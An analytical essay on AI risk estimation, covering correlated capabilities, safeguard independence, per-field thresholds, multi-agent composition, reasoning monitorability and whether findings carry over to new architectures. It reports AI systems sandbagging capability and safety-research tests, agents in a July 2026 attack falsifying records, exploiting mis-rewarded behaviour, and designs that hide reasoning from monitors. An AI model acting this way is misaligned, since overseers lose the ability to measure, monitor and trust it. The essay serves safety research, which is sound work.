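The last column falls as the correlation rises because coupling concentrates the dangerous capability levels in fewer possible systems. Coupling therefore makes a disaster less likely if any one of the capabilities could cause it alone. It raises the risk only for harms that need several capabilities together.

The effect grows with the number of capabilities a harm needs. If it needs six, each with a 10% probability, the chance of having all six is one in a million if they are independent. A 10% credence in full coupling raises this to about 1%, which is ten thousand times as high. An estimate that treats a long list of requirements as independent can therefore make a harm look much less likely than it is.

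Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may depend on humans to bridge its gaps, which arguably makes it less likely to escape control by itself. That is less reassuring if a human wants to help it do harm. If a person can supply any one missing capability, the system needs only two of the three, and the probability under independence rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. Under full coupling it stays at 10%, so the assumption about coupling then changes the estimate by a factor of less than four.

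### Propensities, access and safeguards

In Bengio and colleagues' account, loss of control requires an AI system to have the capability for it, a propensity to use its abilities harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. If the chances of these three were 10%, 10% and 50%, multiplying them would give 0.5%.

But these factors probably aren't independent either. Companies have good reason to give more access to systems that work well, so a very capable system is more likely than average to have the means to do damage. Bengio and colleagues also report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit unwanted behaviour that training rewards by mistake. Suppose 20% of systems with the dangerous capabilities have the propensity, and 90% of those have the access. The estimate then more than triples, to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.8%.

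The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, *GPT-5.6*, quotes the company's argument that severe harm requires "a chain of successful steps" and that its safeguards place barriers throughout the chain. If three barriers each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand gets through when they fail independently, but one in ten does when any trick that defeats one defeats them all. One lesson in OpenAI's report on the July incident is that security controls must be independent of one another.

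### Predicting one ability from another

Coupling also determines how much testers can learn about a dangerous ability from a model's general ability. Suppose both abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models, and their correlation is *r*. For a model with general ability *G*, linear regression predicts a dangerous ability of *rG*, and actual values vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

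The table compares an average model with a successor whose general ability is 2 standard deviations higher. It shows results for a correlation of 0.68, the median that Epoch AI found between benchmarks on different subjects, and for 0.3, because dangerous abilities may well be less closely related to general ability. It places the danger level at 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

| | Correlation 0.68 | Correlation 0.3 |
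|---|---|---|
| Predicted rise in the dangerous ability | 1.36 | 0.60 |
| Spread around the prediction | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the average model is dangerous | 2% | 6% |
| Chance that the successor is dangerous | 42% | 17% |

At the higher correlation, the rise in general ability makes a model about 21 times as likely to be dangerous, so a general index would give a useful early warning. The same rise makes danger only three times as likely at the lower correlation. An average score on the index would also be weaker evidence of safety, since one in 17 average models would already be dangerous.

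Morris and colleagues propose this kind of early warning. They suggest that developers track a model's general floor, its baseline level across abilities, because a higher floor makes dangerous peaks more likely. They also warn that developers could miss a sudden peak if they tracked only the floor. The calculation supports both points, though the proposal is an argument rather than an experimental finding.

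Strong coupling also means that a model's weakness in a dangerous ability is likely to disappear sooner as its general ability improves. If a model starts at the average and its general ability rises by half a standard deviation a year, its predicted dangerous ability would reach the danger level after about 4.4 years at a correlation of 0.68 and after 10 years at 0.3. A developer relying on a model's lack of virology skill, for example, would therefore have less than half as long at the higher correlation as at the lower one before that weakness was likely to disappear.

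How long a weakness in one capability lasts depends on its cause. Suppose a developer filters virology out of the training data, which leaves the model 1 standard deviation below the level that its general ability predicts. If the successor gets the same filter and stays 1 standard deviation below, its predicted virology ability is 0.36 instead of 1.36, still well short of the danger level of 1.5. But if the weakness was an accident of one training run, there is no reason to expect it in the successor. Knowing the correlation isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

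### Capability thresholds, one field at a time

Developers mostly set capability thresholds separately for each field. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels for areas including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

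In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level. In September it confirmed that Astra was, making it the first model to reach that level. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score for known vulnerabilities on a public benchmark, and that it found two real, previously unknown flaws in an internal test. OpenAI described what Astra can do "With the right tools and access", so the finding is partly about the tools and access the model is given.

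If capabilities are positively correlated, learning that one is dangerous raises the probability that another is too. In the bell-curve model, where each capability has a 10% chance of being dangerous, that probability rises to 22% at a correlation of 0.3 and to 45% at 0.68. If capabilities were independent, it would stay at 10%, and Astra's cybersecurity result would be no evidence about its biology capability. Crossing a threshold in one field is therefore a reason to retest the others early. The increase should be smaller if the result came from specialised training. In its August evaluation, OpenAI found that Astra had improved significantly in agentic coding and cybersecurity, but the training that produced those gains may have done little to improve its biology capability.

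Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations of capabilities. A model might be just below the thresholds for cybersecurity, persuasion and planning, and trigger no extra safeguards, even though the three together are enough for a serious attack. Bengio and colleagues warn that capabilities may interact in ways that nobody understands well yet, which makes it harder to know when a system has become dangerous.

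A threshold for one model may not describe a group of agents either. OpenAI had judged that the GPT-5.6 models did not reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it says that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model later carried out the July attack. OpenAI made that judgement about individual models, but the attack involved hundreds of agents working together. The unreleased model did most of the work, so the attack doesn't show that the judgement was wrong.

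Astra's design may also make its reasoning harder to monitor, which would weaken a safeguard against misuse in every field, including those where its scores had not changed. Rediff describes reports that the model uses "recurrent depth", the approach of looped transformers, and safety researchers objected to it for this reason.

### Arguments from a missing ability

Some safety arguments rest on what a model can't do. If a harm requires abilities A, B and C, and a model lacks C, that model can't cause the harm on its own, however good it is at A and B. The argument is valid whether or not the abilities are coupled, but coupling matters when someone applies it to the next model.

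Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 is an example. The *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold, which concerns the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic's reasons are that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, across the assessment's tests, and that it didn't improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how well the model can replace scarce human experts.

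The missing abilities stayed weak while the new model improved, but this doesn't establish that they are separable from the rest. Opus 5.5's gains were over an older model, Claude Opus 5. Compared with Mythos 5.1, it was equal or slightly better at AI research and equal or better on every cyber test that Anthropic reports. If general ability rose by only 0.2 standard deviations from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5, even a correlation of 0.68 would predict a rise of 0.14 in the weak abilities, which would be hard to detect. The weaknesses may therefore still disappear after a larger rise in general ability.

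Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader argument of this kind about misalignment, where a model pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. It first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then makes further claims about the models' propensities and the safeguards around them. However, the report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A single jump in scale could then undermine the claims about both at once, and multiplying their separate chances of being wrong would underestimate the overall risk.

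An argument from inability can also fail for the model that developers tested. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. As with refusals, a low score in such cases doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

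Newer models have since replaced the ones in these examples. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by 12 November 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol later that month. The card still has separate sections for biological, cyber and self-improvement threats, but it also includes a general capabilities index. Reporting both makes sense when nobody knows how strong the coupling is, because the index is more useful if coupling is strong, while direct tests of each dangerous ability are useful whether it is strong or weak.

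### Proxy tests

Testers often can't measure a dangerous ability directly. They can't ask a model to help build a weapon and see whether the weapon works, so they use a proxy, such as questions about related but harmless biology. The proxy's usefulness depends on how strongly it correlates with the real ability.

Suppose a model scores 1 standard deviation below average on a proxy, and the danger level is again 1.5 above average. At a correlation of 0.68, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 0.15%. At 0.3, it is about 3%, or 20 times as high. Strong coupling therefore makes a low proxy score stronger evidence that the tested model is not dangerous, even though it also makes a missing ability less likely to stay missing as general ability grows.

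A developer can also break the correlation by deliberately changing what the proxy measures, so a proxy that worked for ordinary models may be misleading for that developer's model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, could still use biology papers that someone gave them, so their low scores would be much weaker evidence of safety for a system with a search tool.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

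Testing each model separately can miss a danger that appears only when models work together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof of this. In its framework, each agent starts with a set of capabilities, and rules specify which combinations of capabilities make others available. The closure of a set is everything the agent can reach from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

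The proof needs only three capabilities. Suppose they are finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit a known flaw, and breaking into the system, which is forbidden. The only rule is that an agent with the first two capabilities gains the third.

| Starting capabilities | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Find flaws | Find flaws | Yes |
| Write exploits | Write exploits | Yes |
| Find flaws, write exploits | Find flaws, write exploits, break in | No |

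Two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one. This couldn't happen if every rule had a single requirement, because two agents together could reach only what one or the other could already reach alone.

Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon isn't new. Security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions can combine into dangerous ones. The proof also makes the narrow assumptions that an agent either has a capability or doesn't, that it never loses one, and that the rules are known in advance. Real abilities are unreliable. If one agent finds a flaw 30% of the time and another can exploit it 20% of the time, each joint attempt has a 6% chance of success, but the proof treats success as certain. It also leaves out propensities and safeguards, so it can show that a combination is possible but not how likely it is to cause harm.

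The paper also proposes checking a group of agents by seeing whether their combined capabilities contain any of the smallest unsafe sets. This requires the developer to know those sets, and finding them is the hard part. Twenty capabilities form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and testing capabilities one at a time doesn't reveal which combinations are dangerous.

Spera also examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. The figure is preliminary, comes from one researcher at a company, and describes ordinary tool use, not dangerous abilities. Another result in the paper is that adding a capability later never brings a larger gain than adding it earlier. This fails in the paper's own three-capability example, where the first capability adds only itself, while the second adds itself and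 the forbidden one.

The proof still matters for developers who try to keep abilities apart. It doesn't depend on coupling, so it holds even if finding flaws and exploiting them are completely independent across models. A developer could use filtered data to build one model that can't find flaws and another that can't exploit them, and both could pass every test. The separation would protect people only as long as the two models couldn't work together.

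The July incident showed how quickly isolation can fail, since more than 50 agents were on the same message board within a few hours of the first message. It was not a clear example of Spera's theorem, because the agents ran only a few models and seem mainly to have pooled information and attempts, not different capabilities.

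## Do findings about present models carry over to new architectures?

Nearly all the evidence about coupling comes from transformers trained on text, which *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) calls the dominant paradigm through early 2026. Developers may build the most dangerous future systems differently, and researchers disagree about how much the present evidence would apply to those systems.

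### Are language models the right kind of system?

Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, takes the most pessimistic view. He worries about systems that can model the world, plan in secret, and pursue goals that conflict with people's. The only known examples are humans and some human groups. He thinks language models probably belong to a different class, so studying them may reveal as little about the systems he fears as studying gorilla brains reveals about humans.

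Ruthenis thinks that whatever makes a system generally intelligent also lets it scheme, and that language models lack both abilities. He wrote that developers could make these models a thousand times larger without creating an agent that threatens humanity, but that the models would never invent a new field of science either. In his view, any change that removed the limit on their capability would also remove the limit on how dangerous they could be. He worries that a researcher will correctly conclude that current models can't scheme, then fix some weakness with a small change to the architecture without noticing that the conclusion depended on that weakness.

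A review published below the essay accepts that two systems needn't share properties because people call both AI. But it points out that Ruthenis doesn't say which kinds of training still produce a "language model". It adds that learning to predict text written by people with goals could lead a model to develop goals, and that current models do well on so many tasks that they very likely share some of the human brain's key algorithms. The reviewer still takes little comfort from the models' good behaviour, because the theories that predict a later catastrophe also predict roughly this behaviour now.

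The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes the reassuring half of Ruthenis's argument harder to believe. The agents planned over several days and some falsified their records, although the attack wasn't the world-ending accident he had ruled out. He could reply that these models were trained with much more reinforcement learning than the ones he was describing in 2023. That reply is hard to refute because he never precisely defined the class of models he meant.

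Each side says the other has the burden of proof. Ruthenis puts it on anyone who claims that the language-model approach can reach general intelligence. His critics answer that nobody has built the systems he fears, so he needs to name a mechanism that humans and future AI would share. Someone could equally conclude from humans that intelligent beings mostly care about each other. The burden probably depends on the decision. A company that wants to release a new design based on old tests should have to show that the tests still apply, while someone who predicts a specific failure should have to explain its cause.

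### What Google DeepMind assumes

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers set out a plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They mean a system that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The main text lists five core assumptions:

- developers will keep building frontier systems within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future;
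- AI capabilities won't stop advancing when they reach the level of the most capable humans;
- the timeline for highly capable AI remains unclear;
- AI that automates research could set off accelerating growth; and
- capability won't make large, discontinuous jumps if computing power and research effort increase continuously.

The extended abstract leaves out the first assumption and lists the other four. The last one doesn't limit the speed of progress in calendar time, since computing power and research effort could grow very quickly.

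Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly. It includes scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding more efficient algorithms, as well as the tools and scaffolding around a model. State-space models and looped transformers would presumably count. Shah and colleagues' examples of other paradigms are systems that barely use learning, and computer emulations of people. Their assumption could therefore hold even if network design changed enough to couple or separate capabilities.

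Shah and colleagues say that if progress within the current paradigm stalled, their plan would fail fairly gracefully, because the danger would stop growing too. They add that if a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink their approach.

One part of the plan depends more narrowly on network design. The researchers set aside "goal drift", in which a model's goals change as it reasons during use. They argue that current architectures trade long sequential reasoning for fast parallel training, so the risk may not arise without significant architectural innovation. They also argue that AI is likely to lag far behind humans at learning new skills on the spot, and mention ARC-AGI, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. That second reason has weakened, because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports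 a score of 97.5% on the original version. However, a model could solve the puzzles without learning as flexibly as a person does.

### How likely is a large change?

Shah and colleagues expect the current paradigm to last because most of the money and expertise is already committed to it. They cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and they know of no alternative that is close to competitive. But they concede rising costs also give developers a reason to look for something cheaper.

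*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2025, draws on interviews with experts about what still prevents AI from automating most cognitive work. It summarises eight limitations, including unreliability, difficulty with long tasks, and a lack of original insight. Some experts believe scaling up language models will be enough to overcome them, while others believe AI needs a fundamentally new paradigm. AISI mostly interviewed people who hold the first view, so the interviews don't measure how common each view is. Even so, some interviewees thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, which would be a large change in the training procedure. The full report, *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues), says it is uncertain how much future progress will need fundamental innovation and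 how much will come from more computing power.

Sceptics think language models will fall short of human intelligence however large they become. *What General Intelligence Requires* cites a 2019 argument by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis that statistical pattern recognition can't generalise as robustly as people do. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, still held a similar view in September 2026.

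Progress in 2026 has made one of the eight limitations look less durable. AISI used METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and AISI's own later estimate was about four months. Tasks get 3.3 times as long each year if their length doubles every seven months, and 8 times as long if it doubles every four. Progress under the present approach clearly hadn't stalled, but LeCun could still be right that the approach will stop short of human-level intelligence, especially since software is easier to check than most work.

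A full change of paradigm seems unlikely in the next few years, though Bengio and colleagues note substantial uncertainty about whether current shortcomings will be resolved. Smaller changes are already happening. Reasoning models changed the training procedure, several developers have built hybrids, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth. Safety evidence has to remain valid through these changes even if the paradigm, as Shah and colleagues define it, lasts for decades.

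### Methods carry over more easily than results

Some safety researchers think work on language models would remain useful even if the first AI able to take over were not a language model. Researchers can give a question-and-answer test to any system that can answer. They can also repeat many training experiments on a new design, for example by fine-tuning it on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and looking for broader effects. Today's models might help monitor their successors. But the repeated experiments could produce different results, and a test that predicts how language models behave might not predict how another kind of system behaves.

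Methods that look inside a model are more likely to depend on its substrate, the environment that carries out the computation, including the network design. A cash register and a phone can do the same sum, but a diagram of the register's gears doesn't explain how the phone does it. In 2024, Ali and colleagues showed that Mamba's computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to alter tools built for transformers to make them work on Mamba. Scaffolding can also cause problems. For example, a detector trained to find plans in a model's internal activity may miss a plan that an agent keeps in a notes file.

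*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a detector that shows which parts of a method carry over to new architectures. The detector finds "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. Researchers recorded one layer's activity on prompts in which the model's answer is that it is, or isn't, doing something dangerous. They averaged the activity for each answer, subtracted one average from the other, and used the resulting list of numbers to score new inputs. In more than 99% of random pairs, an input with the trigger scored higher than one without it.

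Those numbers refer to one model's units, so they wouldn't apply to another network. The method needs only paired prompts and access to internal activity, so anyone with these could repeat it on a state-space model. It might not work as well there, because its success depended on a large difference between the two kinds of activity.

Results would carry over more easily if different architectures learned the same internal features. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues tested this on a small Mamba model and a small Pythia transformer in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features that ideally each represent one concept. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, they found the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens. They report that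 99.98% of the Mamba features were strongly aligned.

This is weak evidence. The overlap score is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. Nagaraj and colleagues counted a pair as aligned if it scored above 0.35, a threshold they chose after seeing the data, and the best pair scored only 0.41. Even in that pair, only one feature was active on 59% of the tokens that activated either. Two unrelated features would score 0.35 by chance if each were active on 52% of tokens, and the researchers leave measuring a chance baseline to future work. They mention another study that found broad alignment between the same two families using a different measure, so the idea may still be right.

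### Asking what produced a result

Medicine and economics have a similar problem when an experiment in one place has to guide decisions in another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) calls a causal effect transportable if researchers can work out its size in a new population without repeating the experiment there.

Suppose a drug cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. (These numbers are invented.) In a city where three quarters of patients are young, it cures 70% overall. In a second city, where only a quarter are young, it should cure 50%. The calculation is

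*P*\*(cure | treatment) = Σ *P*(cure | treatment, age) × *P*\*(age)

where the asterisk marks the second city, *P*(cure | treatment, age) comes from the experiment, and the sum runs over the age groups. Nobody has to run a second trial, because age is the only relevant difference and doctors can count the patients in each group.

The calculation fails if the drug works differently in the second city. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) contrasts populations that differ in age with populations in which the treatment affects some intermediate step differently. In the latter case, researchers would have to measure that step again. They mark every suspected difference on a "selection diagram" and use mathematical rules to determine whether the effect is transportable. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the task as deciding whether the similarities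 between two populations override their differences.

These rules can't settle the question for an AI design that nobody has built, because nobody knows exactly which mechanisms would differ. Researchers can still name the mechanism that produced a finding, ask whether that mechanism depends on the network design, the training procedure or the system around the model, and then test the finding on at least one other design.

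### A model that lacks virology

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did badly on hazardous biology because the relevant facts were missing from their training data. The cause lies in the training, so a looped transformer or a hybrid trained on the same data couldn't recall those facts either. The gap could still close if the new design were much better at inferring missing facts from ordinary biology, if someone gave the model a search tool, or if it kept learning after release.

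Their other main finding, that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning on dangerous biology, is less likely to carry over, because it depends on how quickly a network learns new facts, which varies between designs. For example, the linear models that stored more knowledge than transformers in Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks might need less text to relearn virology.

Nobody seems to have tested this by training a hybrid on the same filtered data and repeating both measurements. Before fine-tuning, the hybrid should do about as badly as the transformer. How quickly it would improve during fine-tuning is much harder to predict.

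### Reasoning read from written steps

Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on the limits of the model's architecture, which force it to write out long reasoning, and on pretraining on human text, which makes that writing readable.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure opaque serial depth, the longest chain of simple operations that a system can carry out between one readable output and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time don't lengthen the chain. For example, adding eight numbers takes a chain of three, because the system can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

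The researchers calculated that the depth of Google's Gemma 3 transformers is at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high. The researchers also found that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than dense ones.

Other changes have much larger effects. The table applies their analysis to a hypothetical model with *L* = 60 layers, *D* = 4,096 internal numbers per token and *T* = 100,000 tokens of text. It ignores constant factors, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

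| Design | Longest unreadable chain | For the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L* × (log₂*T* + log₂*D*) | 1,700 |
| Network with recurrent layers | (*L* + *T*) × log₂*D* | 1.2 million |
| Transformer that passes on 1,000 unwritten thoughts | 1,000 times the first row | 1.7 million |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit | No limit |

Mamba probably belongs near the first row even though it is recurrent. Its updates are simple enough to combine in pairs, like the sum of eight numbers, so the chain grows with the logarithm of the text's length. A developer could therefore switch to a Mamba hybrid and keep most of the pressure to write reasoning down, but adding an unreadable memory to an ordinary transformer could remove that pressure. These figures are upper limits on what a model could do without writing its reasoning down, and real models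 may do far less.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the measure that companies can calculate before training a model. A written token counts as a readable break if it got its meaning from pretraining on human-understandable material and the developer hasn't since added new kinds of output or made the tokens stand for something else. By this measure, depth has grown slowly in open-weight models. Tokens still count as readable breaks after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the text illegible in practice, so developers would also have to test readability directly.

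Sheffield and colleagues also warn that a shallow model trained on a deeper model's outputs could inherit dangers from it, such as the ability to hide messages in its reasoning. The depth of the shallow model's own network wouldn't reveal these dangers.

Astra is the first prominent case. After safety researchers objected to its reported design, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Running every layer of a network twice would double its depth, so the statement is compatible with a small amount of looping. If it is accurate, Astra still has to write out most long reasoning. Outsiders could check this by giving Astra and an ordinary transformer problems that take a known number of steps, not letting either write out its reasoning, and comparing how many steps each can complete.

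### How quickly evidence weakens

Ruthenis and his critics agree that evidence weakens as new systems differ more from those tested. They disagree about how quickly it weakens, and nobody has measured the rate. If a finding has a 90% chance of still holding after each change of design, it has a 59% chance of still holding after five. At 70% per change, the chance falls to 17%.

Findings are unlikely to all carry over at the same rate, because the size of a design change is a poor guide to its effects. Canon layers are a tiny addition, yet they greatly increased one linear model's reasoning depth. Replacing attention altogether would probably not increase a model's knowledge of virology if that subject had been filtered out of its training data. A system that learns from experience can also change after testing without any redesign. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* argues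 that testers should track how such a system's behaviour develops instead of assessing it once at release.

Researchers could start to measure how often findings carry over by repeating one safety experiment on several designs. They might train a transformer, a hybrid, a pure state-space model and a looped transformer, each with and without dangerous biology in the training data, then compare how much of that knowledge each design loses without the data and how quickly it relearns it. The eight training runs would cost about $800,000 in total if each cost as much as one of Allen-Zhu's largest models.
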